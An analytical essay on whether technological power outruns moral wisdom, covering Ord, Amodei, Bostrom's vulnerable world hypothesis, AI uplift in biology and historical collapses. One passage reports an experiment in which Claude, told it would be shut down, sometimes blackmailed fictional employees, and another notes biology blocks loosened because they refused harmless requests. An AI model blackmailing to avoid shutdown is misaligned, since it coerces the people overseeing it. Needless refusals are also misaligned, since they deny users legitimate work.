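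Ord's estimate also doesn't require a constant risk of 1 in 6. Someone could reach the same figure by thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 3 every century or zero. The chance of surviving ten centuries would then be about 51 per cent instead of 16, without anyone becoming wiser, because the world might already be safe. But humanity would still have only an even chance in the long run, and if the risk is 1 in 3, society would have to change to survive.

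### A rite of passage

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, returned to Sagan's image in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer.

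The essay concerns AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies. Amodei compares it to a country of geniuses in a data centre and thought in January that it might be only one or two years away. He doubts that "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to handle such power. Because he locates the immaturity in systems, he is describing a governance gap and an understanding gap. His remedies fit that diagnosis and include research into what happens inside AI models and laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices. Near the end, however, he writes that the outcome will depend on humanity's character, "our spirit and our soul", which is much closer to General Bradley's view.

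Amodei warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and objects equally to prophecies of salvation. He believes that some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without evidence, and provoked a backlash. He also rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seize control, because he thinks its proponents treat a vague idea about incentives as proof. He considers humanity's odds good if people act carefully. His own language is sometimes less sober, as when he calls the present a "rite of passage" and imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test. But he supports his warning about AI with experiments. In one, Anthropic's model Claude was told that it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch.

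His most useful addition to the warning is what he calls the trap, which is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. It could be worth trillions of dollars a year, and governments want it for their armies. Every company and government might understand the danger and still go ahead, because each expects the others to do the same. Better foresight would not help much, though enforceable agreements might. He slightly exaggerates how hard AI is to restrain, since he also praises California and New York for passing laws on frontier AI.

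Anthropic is also competing to build powerful AI, so Amodei has an interest in how people see the danger. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) calls the essay as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a call to action. Businesses like models they can control, and Amodei repeatedly recommends Claude's "constitution", a statement of values used in training that distinguishes Claude from competitors' products. Kahn added that he was not accusing Amodei of insincerity.

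The essay appeared the day before Kahn's article, so it is not a reply to him, but it addresses part of the charge. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to gain power, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. He supports some regulation of his own company and higher taxes on great fortunes, and says Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He also writes that people advised the company to stop criticising government policy, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it ignored them. He presumably means that a company can be candid and still prosper, though a sceptic could answer that candour is good for business.

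Amodei's interest in the matter does not make his claims false, and outsiders can check some of what he says about danger. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on Anthropic's word. His claim that the rite of passage is "inevitable" is more doubtful. Healthy children become adolescents whether or not anyone chooses it, but people decide to train each frontier AI model. A company that makes such models has an obvious reason to prefer an image in which making them is part of growing up.

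Amodei argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would continue. Guardini would have called this an "alleged necessity", though it may well be a real one for a company acting alone. The argument is less convincing for companies and governments acting together. In January, Amodei already thought democracies could gain a few years for more careful work by denying chips to authoritarian states, and by September he was calling on the industry to coordinate its pace.

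### Growing up without adults

Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent, but he calculates its age. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so if a million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen. The result depends on the lifespan he chooses. *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years, which would make humanity about eight. If the lifespan were the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, humanity would be less than a week old, and Ord elsewhere describes it as in its "earliest infancy". None of these ages indicates whether people are about to become more sensible.

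The comparison with teenagers is reassuring because most of them grow up. Their brains mature without anyone planning it, and parents, teachers and laws limit the damage in the meantime. We know of no similar process that matures a civilisation. The people who write its laws are going through the same adolescence, and nobody older can restrain them. This is why the astronomer in *Contact* wants to ask the aliens how they survived theirs.

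Insurers know how many teenagers survive because they can count them. Von Hoerner remarked that a single case can be used to estimate an average, but not to tell how wrong the estimate is. He used the solar system as his single case to estimate how many stars have planets, but he had no case for the lifetime of a civilisation, because ours hasn't ended.

It is also unclear what being grown up would mean, since a society could make itself safe by preventing all change, which few people would call wise. Von Hoerner suspected that any civilisation that survived its crises would have to be so stable and sober that it no longer wanted to attempt anything great. If it put survival above all else, it might stagnate for ever, which he called the "crisis to end all crises". Ord would count some futures of this kind as existential catastrophes.

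### The silence of other stars

Other civilisations could supply the missing cases, but astronomers have not found any. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the Manchester astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI may be the reason. A "great filter" is a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a detectable civilisation. Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will face superintelligent machines while all its people still live on one planet. If a war fought with AI weapons or the machines themselves then destroy it, its lifetime L will be only 100 to 200 years.

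He puts this into Drake's equation. The first three terms multiply to about 0.1, and astronomers' optimistic values for the next three also multiply to about 0.1. N is therefore about 0.01 × L, which gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. Astronomers would not expect to detect any if there were so few, and they haven't detected any.

The silence fits this theory, but it fits others equally well. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the middle three terms that are many orders of magnitude smaller. If those terms multiply to one in a billion, the galaxy would probably be silent even if every civilisation lasted a billion years. The filter would then lie in our past, and the silence would be no reason to fear AI. Garrett also assumes that other civilisations arise and develop AI as a matter of course, so he puts the short lifetime into the equation rather than deriving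 it from observations.

The searches have also been small. Drake's first attempt examined two nearby stars for a few weeks, according to NAAPO, a group that ran a radio telescope in Ohio. Even on optimistic estimates, it was very unlikely to succeed. A more recent survey that Garrett cites covered 1,327 nearby stars. If von Hoerner's 40,000 civilisations were scattered evenly among the galaxy's 200,000 million stars, the chance that even one was in that sample would be about 1 in 4,000. Sagan was right that a message would be very good news about our own chances of survival, but the silence so far is only very weak evidence against them, because astronomers have had little chance of hearing a message.

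AI also has a particular weakness as a filter. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be a filter: virtually every advanced civilisation must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to existential disaster. AI may meet the first. But machines that wiped out their makers would still exist, and Garrett himself says a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. To explain the silence, the disaster must also destroy the machines, as a nuclear war might, or leave them with no wish to travel.

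*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but draws a different conclusion from the silence. A civilisation that survived the danger would probably send out at least some quiet probes or archives to help preserve its life and knowledge. Such probes would be much harder to detect than a radio broadcast or a vast structure built around a star, so astronomers using present instruments could easily mistake a mature civilisation for one that had destroyed itself.

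## When a few careless or malicious people are enough

Some people in any civilisation are much wiser than others, but astronomers who estimate how long civilisations last treat each one as a single unit that survives or dies. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered what happens when an invention lets a few people ruin everyone else.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he thinks this is luck, since people have not been especially careful. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

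### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where they needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

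In this invented history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The American government can close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people for keeping them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

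Before anyone had done the physics, nobody could know whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard to make. They are hard to make because of the properties of uranium, not because people were wise.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at harm as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

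The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

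Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questioned whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

Easy nukes are one of four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes.

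| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction and now have the means |
| 2a | A safe first strike | Powerful states, because whoever attacks first survives |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Millions of people, each of whom gains a little from a slightly harmful act |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge the risk |

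The first strike and the warming are governance gaps, because people with ordinary motives do the damage and an enforceable agreement could stop them. The physics experiment is an understanding gap. Bostrom compares two real calculations to show how such a gap could be fatal. During the Second World War, scientists on the American bomb project calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

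### The arithmetic of access

Easy nukes would change premise 2, the claim that moral wisdom falls behind technological power. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so in any one year with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table uses a p of one in a million.

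| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.99% |

A country where one person in a million committed murder each year would have one of the lowest murder rates in the world. But if it had a million inhabitants who could each cause a catastrophe, and they did so at the same rate, it would have about a one in seven chance of getting through two years without one. A few people could therefore ruin a society even if most of its members were wise and decent.

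When access spreads from a thousand people to a million, p has to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion, to bring the yearly risk back to 0.1 per cent. The largest fall in European homicide that Pinker reports was about fiftyfold, and it took centuries. Moral progress at that pace would be far too slow if an invention became widely available within a few years.

But nobody has measured p. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this is also a guess. If p were one in a billion, a million people with access would pose no more danger than a thousand do in the table.

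The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people who plan violence often act in groups. If the million belonged to a thousand groups whose members always acted together, the world would face only a thousand separate chances of disaster, and the yearly risk would fall back to 0.1 per cent. People also copy one another, which matters if a weapon destroys one city at a time, though not if a single attack ruins everything. Bostrom expects that after the first attack on a city, many more people would think of doing the same.

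People also differ in their ability to do harm. Building a dangerous weapon usually takes training, money, patience and helpful colleagues, which someone who hates humanity may find hard to get. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons, which apparently hurt nobody, and then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. So people who want to kill on a large scale sometimes have some of the skill to do it, though Aum had far less than it needed. Technology could reduce the skill required.

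### Does AI make more people able?

This worry is greatest in biology, because a disease can spread without further help from whoever released it. Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners the practical skills involved.

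In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet, and 77 to also use leading AI models without filters for dangerous requests.

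Four of the AI users (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.6. The AI users found the models less helpful at the end than in the second week, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

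Nobody has shown that the figure of 1.4 also applies to the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. If it did, a thousand such people would become 1,400, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent. That increase is worth worrying about, but it is far smaller than a jump to a million people. However, the models in the trial are more than a year old, and leading models have since learned to complete much longer tasks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

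Much of the public evidence about those models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of these weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

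In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it found the question hard to settle with full confidence. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

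These judgements do not contradict the trial, because Anthropic was assessing stronger models and relied on experts' ratings and computer-based tests, whereas Hong and colleagues watched beginners at work. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. People who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch these mistakes, while others tended to build on them. An assistant like this is most useful to people who are already skilled, which limits how many new people it makes dangerous.

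AI may still let more trained scientists do work that would otherwise need a specialist. In another of Anthropic's tests, five teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The teams of general biologists did nearly as well with AI as the teams that included specialists in plant disease, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine people who rated the task thought they could not have done it without the model. Five teams are too few to prove much. The task was defensive, but the same expertise can often help an attacker.

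Also in September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This wording leaves open whether any of them wanted a weapon.

Blocking people from dangerous knowledge also hinders medicine, which needs the same knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same results can heal or harm. It gives vetted researchers access to a less restricted version. Vetting reduces N without requiring anyone to become a better person, but it stops working once an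 equally capable model is freely available elsewhere.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom expected measures like these to help with some dangers and fail against others. Restricting materials, for example, would not work if the dangerous ingredient were as common as glass. He also rejected a halt to all technological development, which he thought would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He argued that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

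To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI examines the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

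Global governance would have to deal with states that wanted to strike first and states that refused to watch their citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that valued privacy too much to use the surveillance tags would endanger all the others.

Bostrom says he is not recommending this overall. He offers it as one consideration in favour of more surveillance and governance, and he lists several against. Despots could use the tags to prevent rebellion. People who knew that everything was on record might become timid and conventional. If fanatics or a narrow interest group captured a world government, it might never be possible to remove them, and people would have no other country to look to as an example of a better life.

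Such a system would also catch many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 plotters, and at that ratio governments would be imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

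The same calculation about access applies to the people who run the system. N would be small, with a few hundred officials instead of a million amateurs, but those officials would also be a danger because they would have power over everyone. The supervision Bostrom imagines for the officers would have to work for the people at the very top too.

Bostrom warns that if governments wait for a clear threat before building such a drastic surveillance system, they might have only days or hours to build something that takes years. He suggests that they could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. But a government with such a system would always be tempted to switch the rest on, and the next government would inherit it.

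His more modest proposals avoid most of these objections. Some biology laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. These measures would not help against a weapon made of glass and batteries, but no such weapon is known, and dangerous biological work still needs laboratories.

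### Making everyone better

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wanted to both monitor people more closely and improve their motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Someone with a gun can kill a crowd in minutes, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many lives so quickly. They thought human morality had evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them, the near future and harms they cause directly. In their view, moral education had improved people over the past 2,500 years, but far less than technology had increased their power.

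They therefore proposed research into moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. They did not claim that such methods were ready. The hormone oxytocin, one of the candidates, has made people more trusting in some experiments but more likely to favour their own group in others, which would be a serious defect in a drug meant to prevent wars.

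Moral enhancement would also leave much of the risk in place. If a treatment halved everybody's p, the yearly risk with a million capable people would fall only from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom thought that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the danger from technologies like easy nukes by even less, only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to ruin civilisation.

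A calculation shows how he could arrive at such figures. Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people, and the number needed is somewhere between 1 and 1,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Cutting the residual to 500 helps only if the number needed is more than 500. The chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10 per cent. If both the residual and the upper limit were a million, halving the residual would have about a 5 per cent chance of helping.

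A treatment that reached almost everyone would work better, but the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu recognized this in a 2008 article, writing that if safe moral enhancement ever became available, there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the British bioethicist John Harris replied to their earlier articles, objecting that moral enhancement threatened freedom. He quoted the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that people who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. He also doubted that a drug could remove bad feelings and leave good ones, since hating someone for his race and hating him for his cruelty may draw on the same capacity. He preferred education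 and better reasoning to such drugs.

Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than others. A treatment that made more people kind would leave everyone able to act for reasons, and better at seeing which reasons matter. They added that better reasoning makes people more capable of harm as well as good, so Harris's remedy might raise N faster than it lowered p.

Harris's objection is strong against a treatment that makes terrible acts impossible, but weak against a mild one that makes kindness easier, because upbringing already does that and nobody calls it slavery. Where one person can cause a catastrophe, however, a mild treatment would leave too many people dangerous, so the only treatment that would work is the one open to Harris's objection. A mild treatment would make more sense in the case of a safe first strike, where a few leaders make the decision,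 though somebody would still have to persuade them to take the treatment.

### Thiel's warning against the warning

Surveillance, world government and compulsory drugs would give some people enormous power over the rest. The investor Peter Thiel thinks people neglect this danger because they are so afraid of other catastrophes. He describes the danger in terms of the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power before the end of the world. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he called the Antichrist "a type", someone who aspires to dominate the world, and gave Nero and perhaps Napoleon as examples.

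According to WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, Thiel thinks the Antichrist could succeed because people are so frightened of nuclear power, fossil fuels and AI that they would give up their freedom to anyone who promised "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. In another part of the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel himself accepted that technology had acquired an "apocalyptic dimension" over the past century or two.

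Thiel and Sam Wolfe's essay on the Antichrist in literature, "Voyages to the End of the World", appeared in the November 2025 issue of First Things, and Thiel discussed it with the editor in the magazine's *Where Is the Antichrist?*. The essay includes a hostile reading of Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, in which scientists keep a pious island safe and prosperous. They think the piety is a disguise, and that Bacon offered science in place of the salvation people had expected from God. In a passage reprinted as *Thiel and Wolfe on the Antichrist in literature* (2025), they praise Jonathan Swift for trying to rid England of "Baconian Antichrist-worship" with *Gulliver's Travels*.

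Bacon's story gives them some support, since nobody checks his scientists. But it does not illustrate Thiel's main argument, because the islanders are not afraid of a catastrophe. They honour the scientists for what they provide.

In July 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay in the magazine. Fortune (2026) reports Thiel's view that the Antichrist might once have looked like a mad scientist but no longer does. According to press reports of his private lectures in 2025, he now expects the Antichrist to be someone who wants to stop science. If the Antichrist can be either a ruler who promises unlimited science or one who promises protection from it, the theory is hard to test. In both versions people exchange freedom for safety, and a secular reader can worry about that too.

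The Cold War is a partial test of Thiel's warning. Bostrom points out that despite decades of fear of nuclear annihilation, governments agreed to only limited disarmament and came nowhere near creating a world state. Fear has done more to increase governments' power at home. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Thiel's warning therefore seems to apply more to Bostrom's freedom tags than to his global governance.

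Some of Thiel's Christian critics think he has misjudged the tradition he draws on. He says he is interested in the Antichrist mostly because nobody else is talking about it, which earlier Christians would have taken as a sign that the Antichrist was near. The theologian Douglas Farrow calls this odd and untrue in *Corrupting the Katechon*. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, cites C. S. Lewis, who advised people living in an atomic age not to exaggerate how new their situation was. The magazine also complains that Thiel sounds as if he alone could save the world.

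The magazine raises a more serious objection through a historical example. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's rulers portrayed Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own country as the new Israel. Seen & Unseen warns that the reaction to a supposed Antichrist can be as destructive as the man himself. Anyone who believes a world tyrant is coming has a reason to accept harsh measures against him, so Thiel's fear can be exploited like the fears he criticises.

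Thiel also has a personal interest in the argument. He invests in AI companies, which would lose money if governments restricted the technology, and he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. His warnings about tyranny invite suspicion because his company helps governments watch people, though his argument could still be right.

Ord counts permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so people who fear AI or pandemics have reason to take Thiel seriously. But Thiel does not estimate how likely such a tyranny is, and his argument is much weaker against limited precautions than against total surveillance. For example, a laboratory that checks the background of everyone who handles dangerous germs reduces the number of people able to start a pandemic without giving anyone power over the world.

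## Have societies been ruined by technology they could not govern?

Bostrom and Thiel argued about disasters that have not happened. People who warn about technology also cite past disasters to support premise 3, that power unmatched by wisdom leads to ruin. A past disaster supports the premise only if technology caused the damage. It also matters whether the society ended or recovered, and whether people understood the danger, since ignorance and recklessness need different remedies.

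Supporters of the premise usually cite the first four cases in the table. Critics cite the ozone layer, and both sides claim nuclear weapons.

| Case | Did technology do the damage? | Did people understand the danger? | Did the society end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt in southern Mesopotamia, about 2400–1700 BC | Perhaps some of it | Probably, at least in part | Its cities declined and power moved north |
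| Rapa Nui (Easter Island), before 1722 | Forest loss, but probably no collapse | Unknown | No |
| Musket Wars in New Zealand, 1807–1845 | It made old conflicts deadlier | Yes, soon | Most Māori tribes survived, but the Moriori nearly died out |
| The Aral Sea, since 1960 | Yes | In part | No, though people abandoned fishing villages |
| The ozone layer, since the 1930s | Yes | Only after about 40 years | No |
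| Nuclear weapons, since August 1945 | No use in war | Yes | No |

### Salt in the fields of Sumer

Farmers in southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, watered their fields from rivers that carried small amounts of salt. The plain drains badly, so water the crops did not take up collected underground and raised the water table. In the heat, salty water rose through the soil and evaporated, leaving salt around the roots.

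Jacobsen and Adams (1958), in *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture*, argued that changes in soil salinity and sedimentation "contributed to the breakup of past civilizations". Altaweel, in *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia*, gives the figures behind the theory, taken from ancient records. Fields at Lagash yielded 2,537 litres of grain per hectare in about 2400 BC and 1,460 litres three centuries later. By about 1700 BC, fields at Larsa yielded only 897. Barley, which tolerates salt better than wheat, rose from 80 per cent of the crop in about 2350 BC to almost 98 per cent some three hundred years later.

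Powell (1985), in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, attacked the theory. In Altaweel's account of the criticism, salt may never have been a serious problem, because farmers knew how to limit it by resting a field or flushing the salt out with extra water. Artzy and Hillel (1988), in *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization*, replied that nobody in ancient conditions could have controlled salinization in practice.

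The yields are weaker evidence than they look. Larsa and Lagash were in different parts of the plain, so the lowest figure may partly reflect poorer land, and nobody knows what a normal harvest was. Altaweel used a computer model of fields around two other cities, Nippur and Uruk, to test what farmers could have done. In the model, resting and flushing the fields kept them productive for longer, but salt could still eventually have become a major constraint. This supports a position between Powell's and his critics'.

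None of these accounts depends on a lack of moral wisdom. If Artzy and Hillel are right, salt would have built up in the fields however kind or patient the farmers were. The archaeologist McGuire Gibson came closest to the warning in 1974, when he suggested that governments that wanted more grain had overridden what farmers knew and pushed them to plant fields that should have been rested. Egyptians had ambitious rulers too, but they irrigated the Nile valley for thousands of years with much less trouble because the river flooded every summer and washed the soil.

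Settlement in the south shrank for about five hundred years after 2000 BC, while Babylon and other places further north grew powerful. The decline was real but slow, and Babylonian scribes went on copying Sumerian texts for many centuries.

### Rapa Nui

Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005) made Rapa Nui the best-known example of a society that ruined itself. In his account, the islanders numbered perhaps 15,000, cut down their forest, and then starved and fought until most of them were dead. This supposedly happened in the 1600s, before any European had seen the island.

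Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested the theory with DNA from fifteen islanders whose remains collectors had taken to France. A population that shrinks drastically leaves a mark in its descendants' genes, because they all inherit from the few survivors. The researchers simulated many possible histories of the island and compared the results with the real genomes. Histories in which half or more of the people died in the 1600s did not fit. The best fit was a history in which a small group of settlers grew slowly in number until the 1860s. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* reached a similar conclusion from different evidence.

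The genomes are weaker evidence against a smaller population loss, and they cannot show how much the islanders damaged their environment. The forest did disappear, probably because of felling and rats that came with the settlers. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found evidence only against the collapse of the society, not against the loss of the forest. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Moreno-Mayar called the idea of ecological suicide part of "a colonial narrative". That may explain the theory's appeal, but the genomes are the reason to doubt it.

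Rapa Nui did collapse later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110. The raiders had ships and weapons and no scruples about using them, so this was power without moral wisdom. But Premise 3 is usually the claim that such power destroys the society that holds it, and the history of Rapa Nui suggests that it may ruin a different society instead.

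### Muskets and potatoes

In New Zealand, muskets reached tribes that already had grievances against one another. In 1807 warriors of the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took a few muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua and lost badly. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* describes how Ngāti Whātua dropped to the ground when the guns fired, then charged before Ngāpuhi could reload. Hongi Hika, one of the Ngāpuhi survivors, decided that his tribe needed far more guns, and in 1821 he returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with several hundred.

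Other tribes then had to buy muskets or flee. A single gun could cost 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs. Tribes with guns took captives, who grew much of the food that paid for more guns. Everyone could see the danger, but a tribe that gave up its muskets while others kept theirs would have been the next victim. This governance gap has the same structure as the trap Amodei describes among AI companies.

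Nobody knows how many people died in the Musket Wars. NZHistory says the toll may have exceeded the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* gives about 20,000 as the likely toll, from direct and indirect causes, and some estimates reach 40,000. The total population was about 100,000. RNZ points out that such totals include deaths from European diseases, which war parties and refugees helped to spread. Muskets therefore killed fewer people than the usual figures suggest.

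The historian Angela Ballara doubts that muskets caused the wars. NZHistory reports that she thinks the fighting followed Māori custom and would have happened without guns, though they made it more destructive. She and another historian, James Belich, think the potato contributed more than muskets did, because it fed war parties on long journeys. A harmless technology like the potato can make a dangerous one much worse, and people watching only the muskets would have missed this.

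Belich wrote that the wars stopped "when and because everyone had them", meaning muskets and potatoes. Māori also built forts that could withstand gunfire, and some Christian converts refused to take revenge. Their refusal was a moral change, but it came alongside a balance of power that made attacks unprofitable anyway.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands are a harder case for the warning because, measured by restraint, they were wiser than anyone else in this history, yet their society came closest to ending. Their ancestors had outlawed killing, and they decided to keep that law when two Māori tribes invaded in 1835. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the survivors.

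### Cotton for fish

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world in 1960. Soviet planners then took so much water from its two rivers for irrigation, much of it for cotton, that by 1987 the lake had lost 40 per cent of its area and two-thirds of its water. Micklin, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, reports that the planners had expected the lake to shrink. Several experts thought this was justified, since a cubic metre of river water was worth far more on a field than in the lake. According to *Disaster by Design* (2012), a cost-benefit analysis valued the fishery at a fraction of what the cotton was worth.

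The experts also misjudged how nature would respond. They expected a hard crust of salt to form on the dry lake bed and hold the dust down, but none formed, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto farmland and pasture. They had also denied that the lake affected the climate much beyond its shore. As it shrank, the growing season in the northern delta of one river became about ten days shorter, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice. A few scientists had warned of serious harm, but Micklin found that even they had underestimated it.

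Better science would have corrected the forecasts, but it might not have saved the Aral Sea. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes a commission that predicted in 1975 that the surface would stand at 46.3 metres in 1990. It stood at 38. The commission had assumed improvements in irrigation that the authorities did not make in time. When farms began to use less water per hectare in the 1980s, the authorities irrigated more hectares.

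Of the four cases, this one supports the premise most strongly, because the technology plainly did the damage and people with power chose it despite warnings. About 60,000 fishing-related jobs disappeared. The planners ruined the livelihoods of people who had little say in the matter, but they did not ruin their own society. The Soviet Union fell in 1991 for other reasons.

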